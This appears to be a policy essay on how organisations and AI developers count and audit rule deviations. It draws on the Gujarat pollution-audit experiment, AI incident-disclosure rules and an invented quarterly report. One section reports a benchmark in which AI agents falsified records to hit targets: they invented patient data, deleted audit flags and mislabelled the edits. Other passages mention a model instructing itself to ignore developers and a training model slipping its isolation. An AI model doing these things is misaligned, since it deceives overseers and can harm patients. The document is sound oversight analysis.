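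### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

When no automatic record exists, an overseer usually relies on an auditor, who may have reasons to please the organisation under audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories had to have an outside firm measure their emissions three times a year. The factories chose and paid these firms. On paper, a firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban firms that filed false reports.

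In practice the audits were close to worthless. A factory paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for a year's audit, but at a typical textile plant, taking the required samples cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently made up at least some of the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state regulator. They took 473 factories around two cities and chose about half at random for the reform. For these factories:

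- The researchers assigned the auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These repeat measurements were called back-checks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

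Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked some of the other factories, without passing the results to the regulator. This showed how far the ordinary audits were from the truth:

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as over the limit, across both years | 17% | About 32% |
| Percentage points by which audits overstated compliance, compared with back-checks | 29 | 5 |
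| Airborne-particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

The back-checks show that the bunching was not caused by factories carefully cutting their emissions to just below the limit. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, though some false reporting seems to have continued, given the 39% in the third row.

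About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the reformed audits than at the others. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for some of this difference, and capping their readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement came mainly from the worst polluters releasing less water pollution.

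A regulator that judged the reform by reported violations would have thought it a failure, because the share of readings over the limit nearly doubled. A board that improves its audits should likewise expect the deviation count to rise, and should tell managers beforehand that it won't hold the rise against them.

Honest reports also needed consequences. The regulator ordered or threatened closures or power cuts in more than 70% of its actions against factories polluting at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those against factories just above it. The factories that cut their pollution were those most at risk of these penalties if their readings were accurate. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

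The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Some evidence points to the back-checks and the accuracy pay. Reported pollution jumped at the reformed factories when the accuracy pay began, but stayed flat elsewhere. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at ordinary factories. The reform can't have worked only by attracting better auditors, because the same audit firms reported differently under the two arrangements. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300. They warn that the results might fade over time if auditors and back-checkers began to collude.

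### Auditors whom the audited firm hires

An AI developer that chooses and pays its own outside reviewer is using the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. This gives the reviewer a reason to be lenient, though the reviewer may still be honest, and a prominent firm has more reputation to lose than a small pollution auditor. Making developers change reviewers every few years would not remove that reason, because the reviewer's next client would also be looking for leniency. Gujarat's system failed even though it limited how long an audit firm could stay with a factory.

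Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and an independent body would appoint reviewers and pay them a fixed fee from it. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer appointments in complex fields where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. Longer appointments would also suit AI developers, where a new reviewer might need months to understand the testing systems. There may also be only a handful of qualified reviewers, so assigning them at random would offer less protection than it did in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms took part.

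The back-check is the easiest part to copy. If the main reviewer has examined 60 noncompliance reports, a second team could re-judge ten of them from the raw logs without seeing the first team's answers. The Gujarat engineers came from a class of auditor that never worked for these factories, so they weren't competing for the same clients. A second team needs similar independence from the developer.

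Agreement will be harder to measure for AI safeguards than for pollution. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two competent reviewers may honestly disagree about whether a safeguard was "adequate". Before basing anyone's fee on accuracy, the overseer should find out how often reviewers agree when neither gains anything from the answer. If they agree only 70% of the time, matching the second team on 7 labels out of 10 is not evidence that a reviewer did anything wrong.

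A board that can't change who appoints the reviewer can at least check whether the fee pays for enough time to do the work. If it pays for five eight-hour days and the reviewer has to examine 200 reports from raw logs, each report gets about 12 minutes.

### Practical remedies and their weaknesses

A simple calculation shows how rewards and penalties work together. Ignoring conscience, a manager gains by hiding a deviation when:

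**cost of an honest entry > chance of discovery × penalty for concealment**

Suppose each recorded deviation costs the manager £500 in lost bonus, and audits find one in 20 hidden deviations. The penalty for concealment must then exceed £10,000 for hiding a deviation to lose the manager money on average. If better audits find one in five, the penalty need only exceed £2,500. If head office stops deducting the £500, a modest penalty is enough to outweigh the time and embarrassment that recording a deviation still involves.

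This is the main argument for penalising staff for hiding deviations instead of for having them. But it can be difficult to prove that someone hid a deviation on purpose. The investigation of Cardin took six years and involved more than 500,000 documents and interviews with hundreds of witnesses. A severe penalty can also discourage people who have already hidden something from admitting it. A short period in which staff can log old deviations without punishment would help.

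Other remedies have weaknesses too:

| Remedy | How it protects the record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protected reporting | Staff can admit mistakes without punishment, which may raise the count, as the FAA expected | Careless people may use it as a shield, and reports may never reach the formal record |
| Independent classification, as the FAA planned after Dallas | The person who chooses the label gains nothing from a low count | The classifier sees only what the department notices and passes on |
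| Unannounced checks | Nobody can prepare for them | They are expensive, and organisations let them lapse |
| Several measures read together | Gaming the deviation log usually leaves complaints or payment data unchanged | If the measures form one score, a good result can offset a bad one |
| Measures with undisclosed details | Nobody can aim just below a line they don't know | Staff can't check that the judgement was fair, and secrets leak |

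Staff must know the rules they have to follow, even when measures are undisclosed. A bank can announce that it will test exceptions for splitting without revealing which branches it will examine or how large a gap between exceptions it will allow. It should decide those details before looking at the records and publish them afterwards.

How an organisation treats people who report seems to matter at least as much as the design of its measures. *When Good Safety Numbers Hide Great Risks*, in Occupational Health & Safety, cites a survey of union carpenters' apprentices in which reporting of injuries was 50% less prevalent where workers faced discipline for it. Such workplaces may differ in other ways, so the discipline may not explain the whole gap. Bevan and Hood warn that honest people learn how honesty can harm them. Their example of an honest organisation is St George's, a London hospital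 trust that twice drew attention to poor results in its heart and lung transplant programme and then suspended the work. If a regulator punishes an organisation for disclosing poor results, others will learn to wait until somebody else notices theirs.

Rewarding high numbers of reports could lead people to report trivial matters or split one event into several. A reviewer with 100 hours a month can spend two hours on each of 50 reports but only 12 minutes on each of 500, so serious deviations may get less attention than before. Occupational Health & Safety also warns against chasing report counts, because workers who see many poor reports conclude that speaking up only creates paperwork.

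The article recommends measuring how quickly managers respond, how many reports lead to a verified repair and how often the same hazard returns. These measure corrective work better than the number of closed tickets does, though a manager who needs a high repair rate may turn away reports that are hard to act on. To support making reporting easier, the article cites a factory with an online system for near misses, whose recordable accident rate was 78% lower than that of a factory using paper forms. This evidence is weak because it compares just two factories and relies on the kind of number the article warns against trusting.

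A bonus for the quality of the log avoids rewarding either high or low counts. The reviewer has to start from the work, because a log can label every entry correctly and still omit half the deviations. Suppose a reviewer draws payments at random from the bank's payment system and finds 10 deviations, 8 of which the branch logged. The branch scores 80% for completeness, the same as if it had logged 16 out of 20. But by the Wilson formula used for Dallas, 8 out of 10 is consistent with true completeness anywhere from 49% to 94%. It would be fairer to score a whole region over a year than to pay one branch manager on ten events.

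The Gujarat formula scored auditors on the average difference between their readings and the back-checks, so an auditor could offset an understatement of one pollutant by overstating another. A bank should count a missed deviation and a false entry as two errors, so that they don't cancel out.

For most organisations, I would pay managers nothing for a low deviation count, spend the money on independent checks, and penalise people who deliberately conceal deviations. Managers should still face consequences for what the checks find, especially for serious deviations that recur after they promised to fix them. A target for the count makes sense only where the record doesn't depend on the managers being judged.

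### AI agents with performance targets

AI agents, models that use software tools to do multi-step tasks, now write and sort many of these records. Their instructions often include a performance target, and some falsify records to reach it, even though they don't receive bonuses.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 simulated workplace tasks in which an agent could miss its target honestly or reach it by breaking a rule. The 2026 revision tested 12 models. The share of runs with an intentional violation ranged from zero to 62.8% across models, and was at least a quarter for most of them. The violations included deleting audit flags and inventing patient data.

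In one task, an agent had to invite at least 50 patients a day to a clinical trial, but only those who met the medical criteria. Of the 55 patients on file, 30 qualified and the other 25 had a test result just over the limit. One model decided, without evidence, that the 25 results were probably typing errors, replaced them with invented values and described the changes as data quality corrections. A reviewer who rechecked the patients using those files would have found nothing wrong. Auditing a sample therefore works only if the agent that classifies events can't alter the raw evidence, or if the organisation keeps an untouched copy.

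One version of each task ordered the agent to ensure the result, and the other only made clear how much depended on it. Where both versions ran successfully, the models broke the rules in 34% of runs with the order and 29% without it, so they didn't need a direct order to break them. Both versions set a target, so the benchmark can't show how many of the violations the targets caused.

The setting also seemed to matter. In two tasks that asked for almost the same statistical check, the models broke the rules in 67% of runs when the result was for a journal submission and in 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. Each task had only about two dozen runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is too large to be luck. An organisation therefore shouldn't assume that an agent that records payment deviations honestly will do the same with safety tests.

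Newer models were not reliably better. The violation rate fell in five of nine model families and rose in four. Only two of the changes were clearly larger than chance, and both were increases. One model had no violations in 80 runs, so the behaviour isn't inevitable.

Li and colleagues also asked the models to judge their own runs afterwards. The models labelled about 83% of the runs with violations as unethical. This suggests that having a model review each agent's work in a separate session, with no target to meet, would be a cheap safeguard. The review would still miss some violations, so a person should check a random sample of the runs it approves.

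These results come from artificial tasks with deliberate loopholes, and other AI models scored the runs without a human checking the scores. They don't show how often agents falsify records in real workplaces. But the incentive to falsify is easy to remove. An agent that sorts deviation reports doesn't need to know the department's target, so its instructions can leave the target out.

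## A worked example of reading an AI developer's deviation report

Directors, auditors, officials and the public may all want to know how well an AI developer follows its own safety rules. As of December 2026, each has different documents, none of which contains everything needed to interpret a deviation count.

### What each reader receives as of December 2026

Under version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic gives its directors a quarterly update on reports of possible noncompliance, "whether substantiated or not". This is close to a regular count. Directors who hear only about confirmed breaches can't tell how many reports managers rejected. With this update, if staff file 12 reports in a quarter and the company confirms one, directors can ask who judged the other 11.

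Anthropic must promptly tell its board about a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but it doesn't have to tell the public. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which must cover noteworthy cases where its safeguards differed from those it described last time. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. A separate outside review of the Risk Report is required only if the report covers an extremely capable model and omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests one.

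Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, consider the Risk Reports valuable but point out that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting, since Anthropic judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also relay the company's argument that its old policy discouraged candour, because declaring that a model had reached a dangerous threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

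OpenAI publishes accounts of individual incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes cases that the company made public on 16 September, along with a new disclosure procedure. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and reviewers then put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish the simplest cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which often involve other companies, take longer. Employees who think OpenAI should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership if they are overruled.

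The count of six incidents depends on how OpenAI grouped the events. One incident covers 27 summaries in which a model had left itself instructions, for example to ignore messages from developers. Another covers two uploads to public file-hosting services, in October and January.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* appeared on 18 November and covers the company's safeguards from training to release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release to customers. Each review covers the model and its safeguards. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The company investigates every safeguard failure, whether or not it caused harm, and discloses the failure when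 it considers disclosure possible and appropriate.

The same report describes an incident on 20 September, when a model in training sent a question to an external chatbot through a gap in its isolation. The monitoring system caught this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. A reader learns far more from those times than from a yearly total that rises by one.

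OpenAI also wants to develop safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so a given model may not have one yet. Where one exists, an auditor can usefully ask about each deviation whether the argument depended on the safeguard that failed.

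### What the law and the White House accord add

Regulators receive reports about serious incidents, but these don't amount to a deviation count. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the duties under California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", such as a model deceptively undermining its developer's controls, and 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. Large developers must also send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

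Under the EU code, the deadline ranges from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for some other serious harms. Companies must explain the root cause and the chain of events, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also submit a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting it on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

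The public doesn't see most of this. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that California's public records law does not cover the incident reports, though the state may share them with legislators and other authorities. The reports can also be brief. According to CounselStack's copy of the statute, a report needs the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers submit the summaries about internal use confidentially.

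A round of evaluations that finishes three days late would trigger none of these deadlines. Yet under SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. A company can therefore be fined for a deviation it doesn't have to report, which makes voluntary disclosure riskier. Readers also need to know which document a company means by its framework. Anthropic uses a separate compliance framework for SB 53, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy isn't automatically a breach of California law.

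As of January 2026, New York's RAISE Act, which sets a 72-hour limit for reporting an incident, was due to take effect at the start of 2027. CPO Magazine describes an Illinois bill that has the same limit and would also require an annual third-party audit.

At the federal level there are only voluntary commitments. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the administration in December:

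| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring in minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to have a committee of independent directors meet to check compliance |

The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet every date in the table before an auditor had checked any records.

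### The shortfalls that Anthropic published in 2024

Anthropic's disclosure of October 2024 is short, but it is a useful sample of what a developer can publish about its own deviations:

| What fell short | What Anthropic did about it | What a reader would still want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Staff finished a round of evaluations 3 days after the three-month interval | Lengthened the interval to six months and clarified its definition | Whether earlier rounds were on time |
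| Staff replaced the placeholder tasks in a test of autonomy without updating the policy | Removed the ambiguity about whether they had to | Whether anyone asked for an interpretation beforehand |
| Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance | Began to track such gaps systematically | How many evaluations, and how far the results might change |
| Staff had not designed the evaluations in one domain to establish a required safety margin | Noted the problem in the new policy | Which domain, and how large the margin probably was |

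The margin in the last row was meant to ensure that a model could be scaled up about sixfold before reaching a dangerous capability. Anthropic said its methods could not predict this with confidence, so it had relied on past observations and rough estimates.

For each of the four shortfalls, the company explained what had happened and what it did next. Few organisations volunteer this much, and it gives outsiders enough information to dispute the company's judgement. But in three of the four cases, the company responded by changing or clarifying the policy. If staff had behaved the same way the following year, the company would probably have had one deviation to disclose instead of four.

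The new rules may well be better. Anthropic found that the three-month interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over improving the tests. The company also concluded that it needed a better process for tracking compliance, so other shortfalls may have gone unnoticed.

### An invented quarterly report

Larkfield is an invented AI developer, and so are all the figures for it. Its framework requires staff to test models before release, to keep certain safeguards switched on, and to get a senior executive's approval for any exception that lasts 14 days or more. At the end of September the safety manager sends the board's safety committee this summary:

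| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Deviations | 40 | 22 |
| Process observations | 80 | 200 |
| Informal contacts | 12 | 30 |
| Exceptions | 30 | 34 |
| Exceptions that lasted exactly 13 days | 3 | 15 |
| Exceptions that lasted 14 days or more | 9 | 1 |
| Share of internal model use under monitoring | 90% | 90% |

In a covering note, the manager highlights a 45% fall in deviations. If the company was equally busy in both quarters, the coin-toss calculation used for the bank branch gives a probability of only about 0.03, so luck is a poor explanation. The committee still has to find out whether staff broke fewer rules or the company recorded deviations differently.

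Labels are the first thing to check. Larkfield introduced "process observations" in April for small departures from procedure that "had no effect on safety". Under this definition, a skipped required test could be recorded as an observation if the model later turns out to be harmless, even though skipping the test broke the rule. Deviations have fallen by 18 while observations have risen by 120, so relabeling could account for the entire fall. The rise in observations might also come from staff reporting trivial matters more diligently.

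The committee asks an independent auditor to find out. The auditor draws 50 of the 200 observations at random, mixes them with the 22 deviations and removes the labels. A reviewer then judges all 72 from the raw logs. The reviewer agrees that the 22 were deviations, but finds that 4 of the 50 observations were deviations too:

**missed deviations = 200 × 4 ÷ 50 = 16**

**corrected count = 22 + 16 = 38**

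The estimate is rough because the sample contains only four such events. The Wilson formula used for Dallas gives a range of about 6 to 38 missed deviations, and a more conservative exact method gives 4 to 38. The wider range puts the true count for the quarter between 26 and 60.

The four events the reviewer identified should go into the log straight away, which brings the recorded count to 26. The other 12 are an estimate for the 150 observations nobody has re-read. One person could read those at half an hour each in about 75 hours, or two weeks' work. Replacing the estimate with an actual count seems worth that time for a company with this much at stake, particularly if any of the four events was serious.

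### Auditing the earlier quarter too

The similarity between 38 and 40 doesn't show that little has changed, because only the 38 includes mislabelled events. Some of the second quarter's 80 process observations may have been deviations too. The 40 may also include matters that should never have counted, which could be why Larkfield introduced the new label.

To compare like with like, the auditor has to re-judge the 40 deviations and a sample of 50 observations from the second quarter. Depending on the result, the comparison could go either way:

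| Result of the second-quarter audit | Corrected second-quarter count | Change from there to 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of the 40 were not deviations, and no observations were | 34 | 12% rise |
| All 40 were deviations, and no observations were | 40 | 5% fall |
| All 40 were deviations, and so were 4 of the 50 observations | 46 | 17% fall |
| All 40 were deviations, and so were 10 of the 50 observations | 56 | 32% fall |

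Even the last row would be weak evidence of improvement. If nothing had changed, a gap at least as large as the one between 56 and 38 would occur by chance about 8% of the time, and that figure doesn't account for the uncertainty in both audits. Larkfield should also do the second audit soon, since its April logs may be close to deletion.

### The other lines in the report

Exceptions have piled up just under the approval threshold. Fifteen lasted exactly 13 days, up from three, while those of 14 days or more fell from nine to one. Some teams may be working faster to avoid the paperwork. Others may be splitting long exceptions, and the auditor can check for this by looking for exceptions with adjoining dates. If Larkfield's rule counts renewals towards the 14 days, each run of exceptions that needed a senior executive's approval and didn't get it is a deviation missing from the estimate of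 38. If the rule doesn't mention renewals, there is no deviation to record, but the company should close the loophole.

Informal contacts rose by 18, exactly as much as deviations fell. The matching numbers don't show that 18 deviations were handled as conversations instead, because many of the contacts may be questions about the new label. An independent reviewer should read the notes on the contacts that didn't lead to a formal report. Any deviations among them belong in the log, but the reviewer should first check whether they already appear among the process observations, so that the same event isn't counted twice.

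Monitoring looks steady at 90% of internal use, but two things could have changed without affecting that figure. Staff could have used the models twice as much in the third quarter, in which case unmonitored use would have doubled too. Larkfield could also have raised the threshold for an alert. The committee should ask for the amount of use and the dates of any changes to the alert settings.

The committee can now say that Larkfield recorded 22 deviations and that an audit suggests there were about 38. Nobody yet knows whether this is better or worse than the previous quarter. The committee has no evidence that anyone meant to deceive it, because a vague new label and a busy team could have produced every line of the table.

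### Questions for people inside the company

The safety manager sees the figures first and can correct many of these problems before the report goes out. The manager should start by checking whether any label, unit, threshold or monitoring setting changed during the quarter. If one did, the manager should recount the previous quarter under the new rule or, if the old records lack the detail for that, count the latest quarter both ways. The next step is to check which deviations recurred after someone had promised a fix, since those are the most likely to recur again. The manager should then read the notes on informal contacts. If five engineers ask whether the same rule applies to them, the rule is probably unclear.

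Managers should avoid giving teams a number to stay under. They should also avoid trying to find out who raised an informal concern, even to thank the person, because other staff will hear that someone asked.

A board committee has less time and should start with the worst events, asking how serious they were, how long they lasted, and whether the same thing could still happen. Next, directors should ask who chose the labels, who checked them, and who the checker reports to. They should also read a few of the reports that managers rejected, as Anthropic's directors could ask to do. They should look at the total last, along with any change in how the company calculated it.

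A committee's easiest mistake is to praise a low number. If a director congratulates Larkfield's manager on reaching 22, the director unintentionally makes that number a target, and the manager will have to explain any rise next time. The audit has just raised the figure by 16, and the manager shouldn't be penalized for having agreed to it.

### Questions for the auditor and the regulator

Before accepting the work, an external auditor should ask what the developer wants to leave out of scope and who will see the findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the White House accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them or what independence requires. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. This gap is real, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter standards.

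The auditor next asks what raw evidence exists and when the company will delete it. The auditor should then decide how to interpret the framework and how many records to sample, and write down both decisions before looking at any labels. If the policy is ambiguous, the auditor can report the count under each interpretation.

An auditor should avoid judging controls that its own firm helped to design, as Desai also warns. Reporting only that the audit found no problems is also misleading. If the reviewer had found no deviations among Larkfield's 50 observations, the true rate could still have been almost 6%, or about 12 missed deviations among the 200. The auditor should give the sample size and the range beside every result.

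A regulator should first establish which of the company's documents the count covers and which version was in force. It can then compare the count with the incident reports it already holds. A serious incident involving a broken safeguard should normally appear in both the incident reports and the company's log, so if it is missing from the log, the log is incomplete. Officials in California, who may receive only a short statement about an incident, could also ask the developer for the fuller account it had to write for the EU.

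Because SB 53 sets its maximum fine per violation, the unit of counting can affect how much a developer pays. If every deviation at Larkfield counted as a separate violation, the maximum total fine would be $22 million on the company's own figures and $38 million on the corrected estimate. The actual fine depends on severity, and most of these deviations would presumably lead to a small fine or none. But a developer may still hope to save money by merging ten deviations into one entry. Regulators can reduce this incentive by deciding in advance how to group related events and by treating promptly disclosed deviations more leniently than hidden ones.

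Regulators also should not inspect a developer less often just because it reports few deviations. Doing so would reward companies for not looking for deviations, and it would steer inspections away from the developers regulators know least about.

### Why a ranking would punish the most candid developers

Members of the public who ranked AI developers' safety by the number of deviations each discloses would mostly be measuring how much each company discloses. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents, the earliest from the previous October. OpenAI would have dropped in such a ranking that day, although its models had behaved no worse than the day before.

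A ranking would also favour vague rules. A company can be three days late if it promises tests every three months, but hardly ever late if it only promises to test "regularly". A company with no framework has nothing to deviate from. If journalists and investors rewarded low counts, a developer could most easily improve its count by rewriting its promises, searching less thoroughly for deviations and publishing less, none of which would make its models safer.

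The figures also describe different things, so comparing the two companies' totals would not be meaningful. The quarterly updates to Anthropic's board cover allegations by staff that the company broke its policy. OpenAI's six incidents are cases of models misbehaving, which may or may not have involved a breach of OpenAI's own rules.

A public reader should first ask what each company promised, then how much of its activity it monitors, and then who found each problem. A company that finds most of its own problems probably has better monitoring than one that learns of them from outsiders. Readers can also compare how long each company took to disclose an incident after it happened. OpenAI took about 11 months to disclose its earliest incident. Its new targets are much shorter, but readers should check when the company starts counting. If it starts only when a reviewer decides that a case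 is ready, it can meet a six-day target however long the case has waited.

The last question is whether anyone independent re-judged a sample of the company's records. Until several developers publish the results of such audits, readers cannot fairly rank them on deviations. They can still criticise a company for a particular failure.

### A one-page reporting format

Most of what these readers need fits on one page. The right-hand column contains Larkfield's invented figures for the third quarter, after the audit:

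| Line | What to report | Larkfield, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Count | Deviations in the log, with the version of the rules and the figure for the previous quarter | 26 after the audit added 4 (40 in the second quarter, which nobody has audited) |
| Severity | Number in each grade, and who assigned the grades | 3 serious, 7 moderate, 16 minor; graded by the safety team |
| Duration and exposure | Typical and longest duration, and the people, models or conversations affected by the largest | Median 2 days; longest 19 days; largest affected 1,200 conversations |
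| Label changes | New labels, units and thresholds, with their dates and a recount of earlier periods | No new labels this quarter; "process observation" dates from April; 200 entries, up from 80; second-quarter recount due in November |
| Informal contacts | Number of contacts, how many became reports, and who read the notes on the rest | 30 contacts; 5 became reports; independent review of the other 25 under way |
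| Monitoring coverage | Amount and share of activity monitored, alerts raised and reviewed, and the result of a test for missed events | 1.8 million of 2 million sessions; 1,500 alerts, all reviewed; caught 17 of 20 planted incidents |
| Audit-sample result | Records drawn, labels overturned, estimated total and range | 4 of 50 observations and 0 of 22 deviations overturned; about 38 deviations in all (26 to 60) |

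If the approval threshold changed, the company can report exceptions on the line for label changes. Otherwise, it should add a short note giving the number of exceptions, their lengths, and any that ran back to back. If the company didn't measure something, it should keep the line and write "not measured" so that readers can see what is missing.

The company should send the same page every quarter, with any corrections to earlier quarters marked and explained. It should not combine the lines into a single score.

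Much of the page could also be public. The company can reasonably limit details that might help an attacker, such as which conversations the monitoring doesn't cover, to its board, auditor and regulator. Anthropic already notes each redaction in its Risk Reports and aims to give a brief reason. A developer that withheld a line of this page could do the same.
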